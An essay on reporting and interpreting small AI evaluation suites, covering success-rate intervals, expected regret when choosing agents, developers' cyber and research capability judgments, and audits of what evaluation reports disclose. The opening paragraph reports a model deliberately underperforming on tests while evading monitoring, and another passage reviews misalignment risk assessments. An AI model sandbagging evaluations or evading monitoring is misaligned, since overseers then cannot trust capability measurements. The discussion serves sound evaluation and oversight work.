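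Failures also count as evidence only if the model was trying. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform without detection. A run of 569 failures would be much weaker evidence if the model had underperformed on purpose.

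The buyer's rule applies here with the relative harms of the two errors reversed. If missing a real capability would be 99 times as harmful as adding unnecessary safeguards, the developer should add them whenever the probability of the capability exceeds 1%. It can therefore be right to add safeguards long before anyone has established that the model is dangerous.

### Choosing between two agents

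A buyer who must pick one of two agents needs to know the expected regret of each choice, but doesn't need to prove that one agent is better. Expected regret is how much success rate the buyer gives up, on average, because the chosen agent may be the worse one. If the buyer chooses A, it is the posterior average of the difference in success rates, p_B − p_A, counting cases where A is better as zero.

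In the earlier comparison, A solved 9 of 10 tasks and B solved 5 of 10. With separate uniform priors, the expected regret is 0.24 percentage points for choosing A and 33.6 points for choosing B. Fisher's test gave a p-value of 14%, so a buyer who waited for statistical significance would pass up a choice with almost no expected downside. If B is already installed, the buyer should compare the expected gain of 33 points with the cost of switching.

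The expected regret of choosing A is larger when the scores are closer. If B had solved 8 of 10, the expected regret would rise to 3.0 points and the probability that A is better would fall to 71%. Further testing could gain at most 3.0 points per future task on average, since even knowing for certain which is better would only remove this regret.

Further testing can remove part of this expected loss. Suppose each agent attempts ten more tasks and the buyer then picks the one with the higher posterior mean. B will sometimes overtake A, and the average gain in success rate over all possible outcomes is 1.3 percentage points. If the chosen agent will do 10,000 tasks and each success is worth $5, the test is worth about $630, compared with about $1,500 for perfect knowledge. At $4 per attempt, the 20 attempts cost $80, so the test is clearly worthwhile. At $397 per attempt, the price with GPT-6-astra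 on the long terminal suite, they cost about $7,900, and the buyer should pick A without further testing. At that price, the test would break even at around 126,000 future tasks.

These figures treat the two agents' results as independent and leave out the cost of building new tasks, which would favour deciding earlier.

### How OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, defines the Critical level for cybersecurity in words. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

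OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work that didn't meet the new requirements. The system card of 3 September concluded that Astra does meet the threshold. OpenAI had already introduced safeguards based on the weaker finding, as the cost rule recommends when a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm.

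Several suites informed the September conclusion. Irregular, an outside security company, ran CyScenarioBench and FrontierCyber. GPT-5.6 Sol is OpenAI's previous model.

| Suite | Tasks | Attempts per task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench, long attack scenarios | 10 | Not stated | 9 solved at least once, 59% average success | 6 solved at least once, 27% average success |
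| Sandbox Bench, flaws in isolation software | 22 | Not stated | 10 solved | 1 solved |
| FrontierCyber, attacks on real products | 226 | Not stated | 86 solved | 34 solved |

The CyScenarioBench result is similar to the invented one, but OpenAI also gives the average success rate, 59%. Without it, a reader could easily have taken 9 of 10 for a success rate of 90%. If every scenario got the same number of attempts, each must have had at least seven, because with fewer, no average over ten scenarios rounds to 59%. OpenAI gives no interval for the 59%, but with seven attempts per scenario and an intraclass correlation of 0.5 to 0.8, its standard error would be 12 to 14 percentage points for new scenarios of the same kind.

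Sandbox Bench has enough tasks for a rough estimate of the overall rate. If each target got one attempt, the 95% Wilson interval for 10 of 22 targets is 27% to 65%. The results by category are much less informative. For example, Astra broke one of three network proxies, which is compatible with almost any success rate.

ExploitBench, a public suite with 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, has a more generous scoring rule than pass@5. The agent makes five attempts at each flaw, and the scorer looks for 16 signs of progress. A flaw counts in full if any attempt runs the attacker's code. Otherwise, the scorer counts each different sign that appeared in any of the five attempts. This rule makes sense for measuring a hazard, because an attacker could combine partial results. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI warns that the model may have known some of the flaws from training. In one task,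 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled another known flaw and used that instead.

The most direct evidence came from just two targets, a browser and an operating-system kernel. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack them without guidance, using up to 64 subagents in parallel. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. It also produced a working attack on the kernel within 12 hours.

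Two successes on two targets are strong evidence that Astra can break into some hardened systems, but they give a one-sided lower bound of only 22% for its success rate on similar targets. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of FrontierCyber's seven hardest challenges. Those seven failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 35%, so they don't contradict OpenAI's experts. Neither result is enough to determine whether Astra can do this in "many" systems, as the threshold requires. OpenAI had to make that judgment, and treating the threshold as met was reasonable given the consequences of a wrong judgment.

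OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about Astra's ability to speed up AI research. One test of this ability has 41 tasks, mostly bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments that had taken its staff hours to days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, which matches 32 of 41 and which OpenAI describes as below its indicative threshold for High capability, the level under Critical. If each task got one attempt, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 87%, so the test shows that Astra is below the threshold on tasks of this kind only if the threshold is above 87%.

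A threshold can be as uncertain as the score. OpenAI set indicative thresholds for three new biology tests partly from a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledges that setting them was difficult. Another biology threshold is the 80th percentile of 12 human experts' scores, so it depends on the few best of them. An interval for the model's score doesn't include any of this uncertainty.

According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cyber capabilities but not the Critical Capability Level above it. Setting the alert threshold below the critical level leaves room for measurement error, but a small suite needs a large gap between the two.

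### Comparisons and surveys in Anthropic's reports

A developer can compare a new model with one it has already assessed instead of measuring a capability from scratch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. The *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Opus 4.8 reached its overall conclusion in a similar way. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this approach reasonable for Opus 5 because the model is about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos model and so falls below the thresholds that Mythos didn't pass.

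The argument works if there is strong evidence that the new model isn't much better, which a small suite can't provide. If two models each solve 5 of 10 separately drawn tasks, a 95% interval for the difference extends about 37 points either way, so the new model could still be far more capable. A series of such comparisons could also miss steady progress if each model is slightly better than the last. Anthropic compares its models on many tests, which helps, but the argument still depends on how large an improvement the evidence rules out.

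Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's opinions to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The company argued in its February 2026 risk report that it couldn't, and that the model therefore posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic's autonomy tests were mostly saturated, meaning the model scored too high on them for the results to be informative, so the company surveyed 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

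METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the survey. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 40% and one who thought it was 0.1% would tick the same box. Anthropic contacted the five employees who first gave a higher answer. Four then gave the lowest answer, and the fifth never answered the question directly. METR didn't think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it noted that following up only on the worrying answers could bias the result.

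More respondents would not solve the main problem. Sixteen employees at one company have seen much of the same evidence, so they can all make the same mistake, just as repeated attempts at one task can. Even if they all agreed that the chance is below 50%, that would not support a decision that requires it to be below 1%. METR recommended adding an answer such as "<1% chance" or letting employees give any percentage.

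METR also questioned whether the risk could be inferred from the capability. AI could carry out all the experiments while people still chose the research direction, and progress might then speed up enormously without full automation. In that case, the survey's answer could be correct but falsely reassuring about the danger. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but judged that the risk report's evidence was not enough to show it. It relied instead on its own tests and on the months the model had been publicly available without credible reports of such automation.

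Anthropic's August report received a similar verdict on a different danger, that a model might pursue aims its developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. If they are right, the argument that risk is low could fail as models improve, even if every test result stayed the same.

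The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers changed no conclusions. METR had much more access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low, so it should require less evidence than a finding of serious danger.

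### Expert judgement or a fixed threshold

Developers have good reasons not to base a decision on a test score alone. Suites become saturated, and models may have seen the answers. Experts can also notice what an automatic check misses. For example, OpenAI's staff saw that the first browser attack had worked against a build that did not have all its protections. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended changes to the company's safety policy by arguing that it needs flexibility.

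A fixed cutoff on a small suite would also produce many wrong decisions. Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it solves at least 8 of 10 tasks. A model with a true solve rate of 70% would meet the cutoff 38% of the time, and one with a true solve rate of 85% would miss it 18% of the time.

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, adds that firms must consider the benefits to defenders, since the same skills serve both attack and defence. That is a fair reason for the loss function to include the harm of restricting a model that would have been safe to release, but those benefits shouldn't influence the estimate of what the model can do. If experts give only an overall verdict, outsiders can't tell whether they thought the capability unlikely or thought the benefits worth the risk.

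Critics worry more that the developer makes the judgement, because it has a commercial interest in the answer and can reconsider a flexible standard after seeing the results. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's record on AI safety, objected that the third version of the company's policy drops commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Outsiders often can't check the judgement. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would not have ended the disagreement.

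A developer could commit in advance to stronger safeguards if a model solves any of ten dangerous tasks, and let experts decide later whether to relax them. With one attempt per task, a model with a 20% success rate would trigger this rule 89% of the time, and one with a 5% rate would trigger it 40% of the time. Five independent attempts per task would raise the 40% to 92% if the tasks were equally difficult. To relax the safeguards, the experts would have to explain why the successes were not a concern. They could also state how probable they think the capability is and what probability they would accept.

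## What a report should disclose, and what reports disclose now

An evaluator who writes "9 of 10 tasks solved, retries not stated" knows how many retries there were. Several research groups have checked how often published evaluations omit such details.

### Audits of published evaluations

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports that gave the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified. The reports used different harnesses, and an afternoon of reading didn't settle which score to cite. They then scored twelve well-known benchmark papers, eight on agent benchmarks and four on older sets of questions or programming problems. They gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of five fields: benchmark identity, harness, model settings (including the number of runs per task), cost, and a breakdown of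 failures.

The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older benchmarks 0.66. None of the eight agent papers reported the tokens, money or time used to run the agent. None identified its test environment precisely enough for someone else to be sure of running the same one.

A single auditor scored each paper in one pass, and scored two of them from the abstract and the code repository's notes because the full text wouldn't load. Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect that a second auditor might change two or three scores, but three half-point changes would move the agent average by less than 0.04. Inconsistent scoring rules matter more. The paper on MBPP, a set of programming problems, got full marks for cost because it reports the computation used in training, while the SWE-bench paper got zero despite reporting the same kind of figure. Scoring both as zero would lower the older benchmarks' average to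 0.59. The harness field, which doesn't apply to the older benchmarks, slightly raises the agent average, which is 0.36 without it, though Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the field lowers it.

The audit covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, and later reports of results may disclose more or less. The audit's five fields don't include an interval, so a paper could get full marks without showing how precise its scores are. Encouragingly, every zero came from an omission, and the auditor found no false statements.

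The second audit looked at model reports, the documents in which developers publish safety tests of a new model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up that standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, with advice from 23 outside experts. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, all three authors of the audit then settled disagreements, and the companies could comment before the scores became final. Only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report.

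Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least in part by at least one report, but the documentation for any single test met far fewer. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part, and the best-documented one in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. Only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals, which were for a virology test, but it gave no human scores to compare them with. The other two reports gave human scores. No report gave an example question, a full account of how the evaluators got the best performance out of the model, or a concrete description of results that would have changed its conclusions.

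If a report doesn't explain how the test format might affect a comparison, readers may miss a real difference between models. On the virology test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. When SecureBio, which created the test, later required models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The o3 report named the easier format but didn't explain how it might affect the comparison.

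The audit's three authors also helped to write STREAM, so they were measuring the companies against their own standard. They chose companies that already published more than most, which suggests that typical practice in 2025 was worse. They also thought that reports were becoming more detailed, and some newer ones give intervals. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint American and British assessment of a Chinese model, gives 95% confidence intervals for success rates in writing software exploits. But OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra still doesn't give the number of attempts per task for the three cyber suites described earlier.

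Reports can also omit known flaws in the test itself. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, checked ten popular agent benchmarks against a list that includes 13 reporting items. None satisfied all 13, and eight had unacknowledged weaknesses in their design or implementation. Such weaknesses can be large. In the airline part of τ-bench, 38% of tasks are deliberately impossible, and an agent passes them by leaving the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore scores higher (38%) than an agent based on GPT-4o (35%).

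### What current guidance covers

NIST has been preparing general guidance on automated benchmarks, numbered AI 800-2. Its notice of 30 January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, opened a first draft to comments until 31 March. NIST had announced no final version by early December.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its *Best Practice* on 23 July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network brings together institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, contributed *What information should AI evaluators share?* to a related series.

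The table compares what evaluators should report or consider under each document. The entries for AI 800-2 follow the description in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

| Guidance | Tasks | Attempts | Settings and budget | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Number used; for a subset, also the full number and how the evaluator chose | Number of runs | Exact model version; how the evaluator drew out its abilities | Uncertainty measures |
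| AI 800-2 (draft) | Results for single tasks beside the average | Number per task, weighed against cost | Settings of the evaluation | Variation between runs and between tasks |
| International Network | Enough for the purpose, by a power calculation where possible | Several per task; the rule for combining them, such as pass@k | Model provider, reasoning effort and other settings | Standard errors or intervals |
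| ISED | What the data set contains and when someone made it | Whether the test concerns one try or many | Model version and settings | Confidence intervals in almost all cases |

(A power calculation gives the number of tasks needed to detect a difference of a chosen size.)

Zhu and colleagues' checklist adds statistical significance, guidance on interpretation and comparison with baselines. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, as the International Network summarises it, is less specific. Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to show internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility. An outsider would need most of the details in the table to check any of these.

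ISED gives the clearest advice on intervals. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and the interval runs from 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson formula. ISED describes this as the range of scores to expect on a different set of similar questions, but the interval is for the underlying success rate. A second set of 100 questions would add its own chance variation, so a range for its score would have to be about 40% wider.

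Much of this guidance fits agent tests poorly. STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, most of them question sets. The network leaves agent tests and the interpretation of results outside its document's scope, though it says many of the practices carry over. For agents, it refers readers to other documents, including AI 800-2, which is a draft. This may explain why STREAM's checklist, the network's document and ISED's post have no item on what an agent carries from one attempt to the next. A model answering a list of questions usually starts fresh on each one, so the issue seldom comes up.

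The network also suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning prompts and only 20% to 30% for the final test, so that prompts aren't adjusted on the tasks that produce the final score. This would leave a ten-task suite with two or three tasks for the final test, and even solving three of three gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of only 37% on the success rate. An evaluator with ten tasks should tune on tasks outside the suite and report that they did so.

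Researchers at Princeton University object that the NIST draft treats the number of runs mainly as a way to increase precision. They want several runs of every task to be a basic requirement, and use five themselves. They point out that a developer can work around failures that always occur on the same tasks, but not failures that move from task to task. This is a good reason to repeat some tasks, but not to run every task five times when new tasks would be more informative. A reporting standard can leave the number of runs open as long as the report states it.

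### A minimum report

A report on a small suite needs ten lines, most of them no longer than a sentence or two.

The report should open by stating its question, including the model version, the harness and the population of tasks the result is meant to represent. Otherwise readers will apply the score to other kinds of work, or mistake benchmark accuracy for generalized accuracy. ISED also recommends that evaluators disclose any ties to the developer, and the opening is a good place to do so.

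A report should also disclose how the evaluator chose the tasks, because readers tend to assume a fair sample. If an agent passes 9 of 12 tasks and the evaluator then removes two of the failures as unsuitable, the pass rate rises from 75% to 90% (9 of 10).

The third line gives M, N and k, so that readers don't mistake success within five attempts for success on the first. The fourth line defines an attempt, the check for success, and anything the agent carried over from earlier attempts. Otherwise, readers might apply the pass@k formulas, which assume that each attempt starts fresh, to an agent that kept notes. The fourth line should also give the score of an agent that does nothing, because this reveals tasks that can be passed without any work.

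The fifth line gives the stopping and rerun rules. A reader who knows that the harness stops after a success won't mistake the share of successful attempts for pass@1. The rerun rule lets readers judge whether some failures were removed from the results as machine faults. The sixth line lists discarded runs, including tuning runs and earlier runs of the whole suite. Without this list, readers could take the best of five runs for a typical one.

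The seventh line is for the limits on tokens, time and money. Without this information, readers could blame the model for a failure caused by a cutoff, or treat a $4 attempt and a $400 attempt as equivalent.

The eighth line gives the number of successes for each task. Readers can't tell from an average alone whether an agent always fails one task or occasionally fails each of them. With the counts, they can calculate their own intervals and compare two agents task by task. The ninth line gives the interval, the method used to calculate it, and the unit of analysis, usually the task. Without the unit, readers could mistake a narrow interval based on a hundred attempts at ten tasks for certainty about performance on new tasks.

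The last line states the decision rule and the date the evaluator set it. The same log often supports several success rates, so readers should know that the evaluator didn't choose the measure or the threshold after seeing which one looked best. In STREAM's version of this line, developers should say which scores would count for or against a dangerous capability, and whether they set those scores before or after the test.

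### The 9-of-10 result in full

Suppose the invented result came from a freight company that wanted an agent to settle invoice disputes. A complete report could look like this.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question and population | How often does the agent settle a dispute correctly on its first attempt? Population: the 240 disputes that staff closed between January and June. Exact model and harness versions attached. The company ran the test itself and has no ties to the developer. |
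| Choice of tasks | Ten disputes drawn at random from the 240. None removed. |
| M, N and k | M = 10. k = 5. N varies from 1 to 5, with 19 attempts in all. |
| Attempt | A fresh copy of the accounts and no memory of earlier attempts. A script compares the final accounts with the correct ones. An agent that does nothing solves 0 of 10. |
| Stopping and reruns | Stop at the first success or after five attempts. Replace an attempt only if the test server fails. This happened once. |
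| Discarded runs | Six tuning runs on three other disputes. No other run of the suite. |
| Limits | 2 million tokens and one hour per attempt. Total cost $80, including the replaced attempt. |
| Successes per task | Six tasks solved on the first attempt, two on the second, one on the fourth. One unsolved after five. (Task numbers attached.) |
| Interval | 95% Wilson intervals with the task as the unit. First attempt: 60%, from 31% to 83%. Within five attempts: 90%, from 60% to 98%. |
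| Decision rule | Fixed before the first run: buy if the probability that the first-attempt rate exceeds 80% is above one half, using a uniform prior. |

The log shows that the agent solved 90% of the tasks within five attempts and 60% on the first attempt, and that 47% of all its attempts succeeded. The company needs only the first-attempt rate. With six successes in ten first attempts, the probability that the agent's true first-attempt rate exceeds 80% is about 5%, so the company doesn't buy the agent. Someone who saw only "9 of 10" and assumed one attempt per task would have put that probability at 68% and bought it.

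Another company might reach the opposite decision from the same report. If its software reliably recognises a correct settlement, it can let the agent try five times, and the relevant figure is 90%. It would still need to check whether its disputes resemble the 240 in the first company's files.

### Cost, secrecy, contamination and gaming

Writing these ten lines takes little effort. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for STREAM's criteria and found that a few sentences were enough for many of them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi supply patches of about 30 lines each that make two open-source harnesses save a record of every run automatically. The minimum report doesn't require new tasks or more attempts, which are the large expenses, so "N = 1" is a complete entry.

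The network leaves open what evaluators with little money should prioritise. For a result like 9 of 10, the most valuable details to add are the number of attempts allowed per task and whether each attempt started fresh. Both take only a few words to report, and without them the result is compatible with almost any single-attempt success rate.

Some tasks are too dangerous to publish. If the ten tasks were attacks on unpatched software flaws, a public description could help someone carry them out. ISED advises evaluators to withhold such material and instead explain how they built and validated the data set, perhaps with synthetic examples. STREAM lets a developer redact most of an example question. The developer can also give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish that body's statement about them.

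For the attack tasks, an evaluator could publish most of the minimum report unchanged. It might describe the population as "unrepaired flaws in widely used server software, found by our staff since March". It would list the tasks by number in random order, without product names, so that readers could see the successes per task without learning which products had been successfully attacked. The evaluator could also publish a hash of the task files before the test. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's record format already uses hashes for prompts and test environments. An outside body could later use the hash to confirm that the evaluator had not swapped or removed any tasks.

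Such a body should say what it checked. "We ran the checker on ten correct and ten faulty solutions, and it judged all twenty correctly" is much more useful than "we reviewed the evaluation". Developers may also want to keep their prompting methods secret for commercial reasons, and Reed and colleagues suggest the same arrangement for those methods. Counts of tasks and attempts rarely need this arrangement.

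Publishing tasks also risks contamination, because developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and later scores will then be too high. None of the ten lines requires publishing the tasks. Reed and colleagues argue that one published example poses little risk, which is true for a large benchmark. In a ten-task suite, one example is a tenth of the test, so the evaluator should write an eleventh task to publish as the example.

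ISED also recommends keeping a large share of the tasks private and comparing results on the public and private parts. The comparison is a weak check on a small suite. With five public and five private tasks, an agent that solves every public task would have to fail at least four private ones for Fisher's exact test to give a p-value below 5%. Keeping all ten private is safer. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, initially for models that handle images as well as text.

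A fixed template can also encourage box-ticking, and ISED warns that rigid reporting rules may encourage gaming. An evaluator could describe the population so narrowly that it fits whichever tasks the agent solved, or report that it discarded no runs when it had discarded four. McCaslin and colleagues tried to make empty answers harder to give by replacing vague questions with specific ones, such as whether someone independently reviewed the answer key. Specific questions help prevent vague answers, but an evaluator can still lie. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions and no false statements, so a template that makes omissions visible would address the problem they observed. It would also force an evaluator who wants to hide retries to write something false, which a former employee or an outside auditor could later expose.

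An evaluator who lacks a detail should write "not recorded" on its line rather than delete the line. Evaluators should not add the lines up into a disclosure score, because a good description of the harness could then make up for a missing attempt count, and readers would still not know what a result of 9 of 10 meant.
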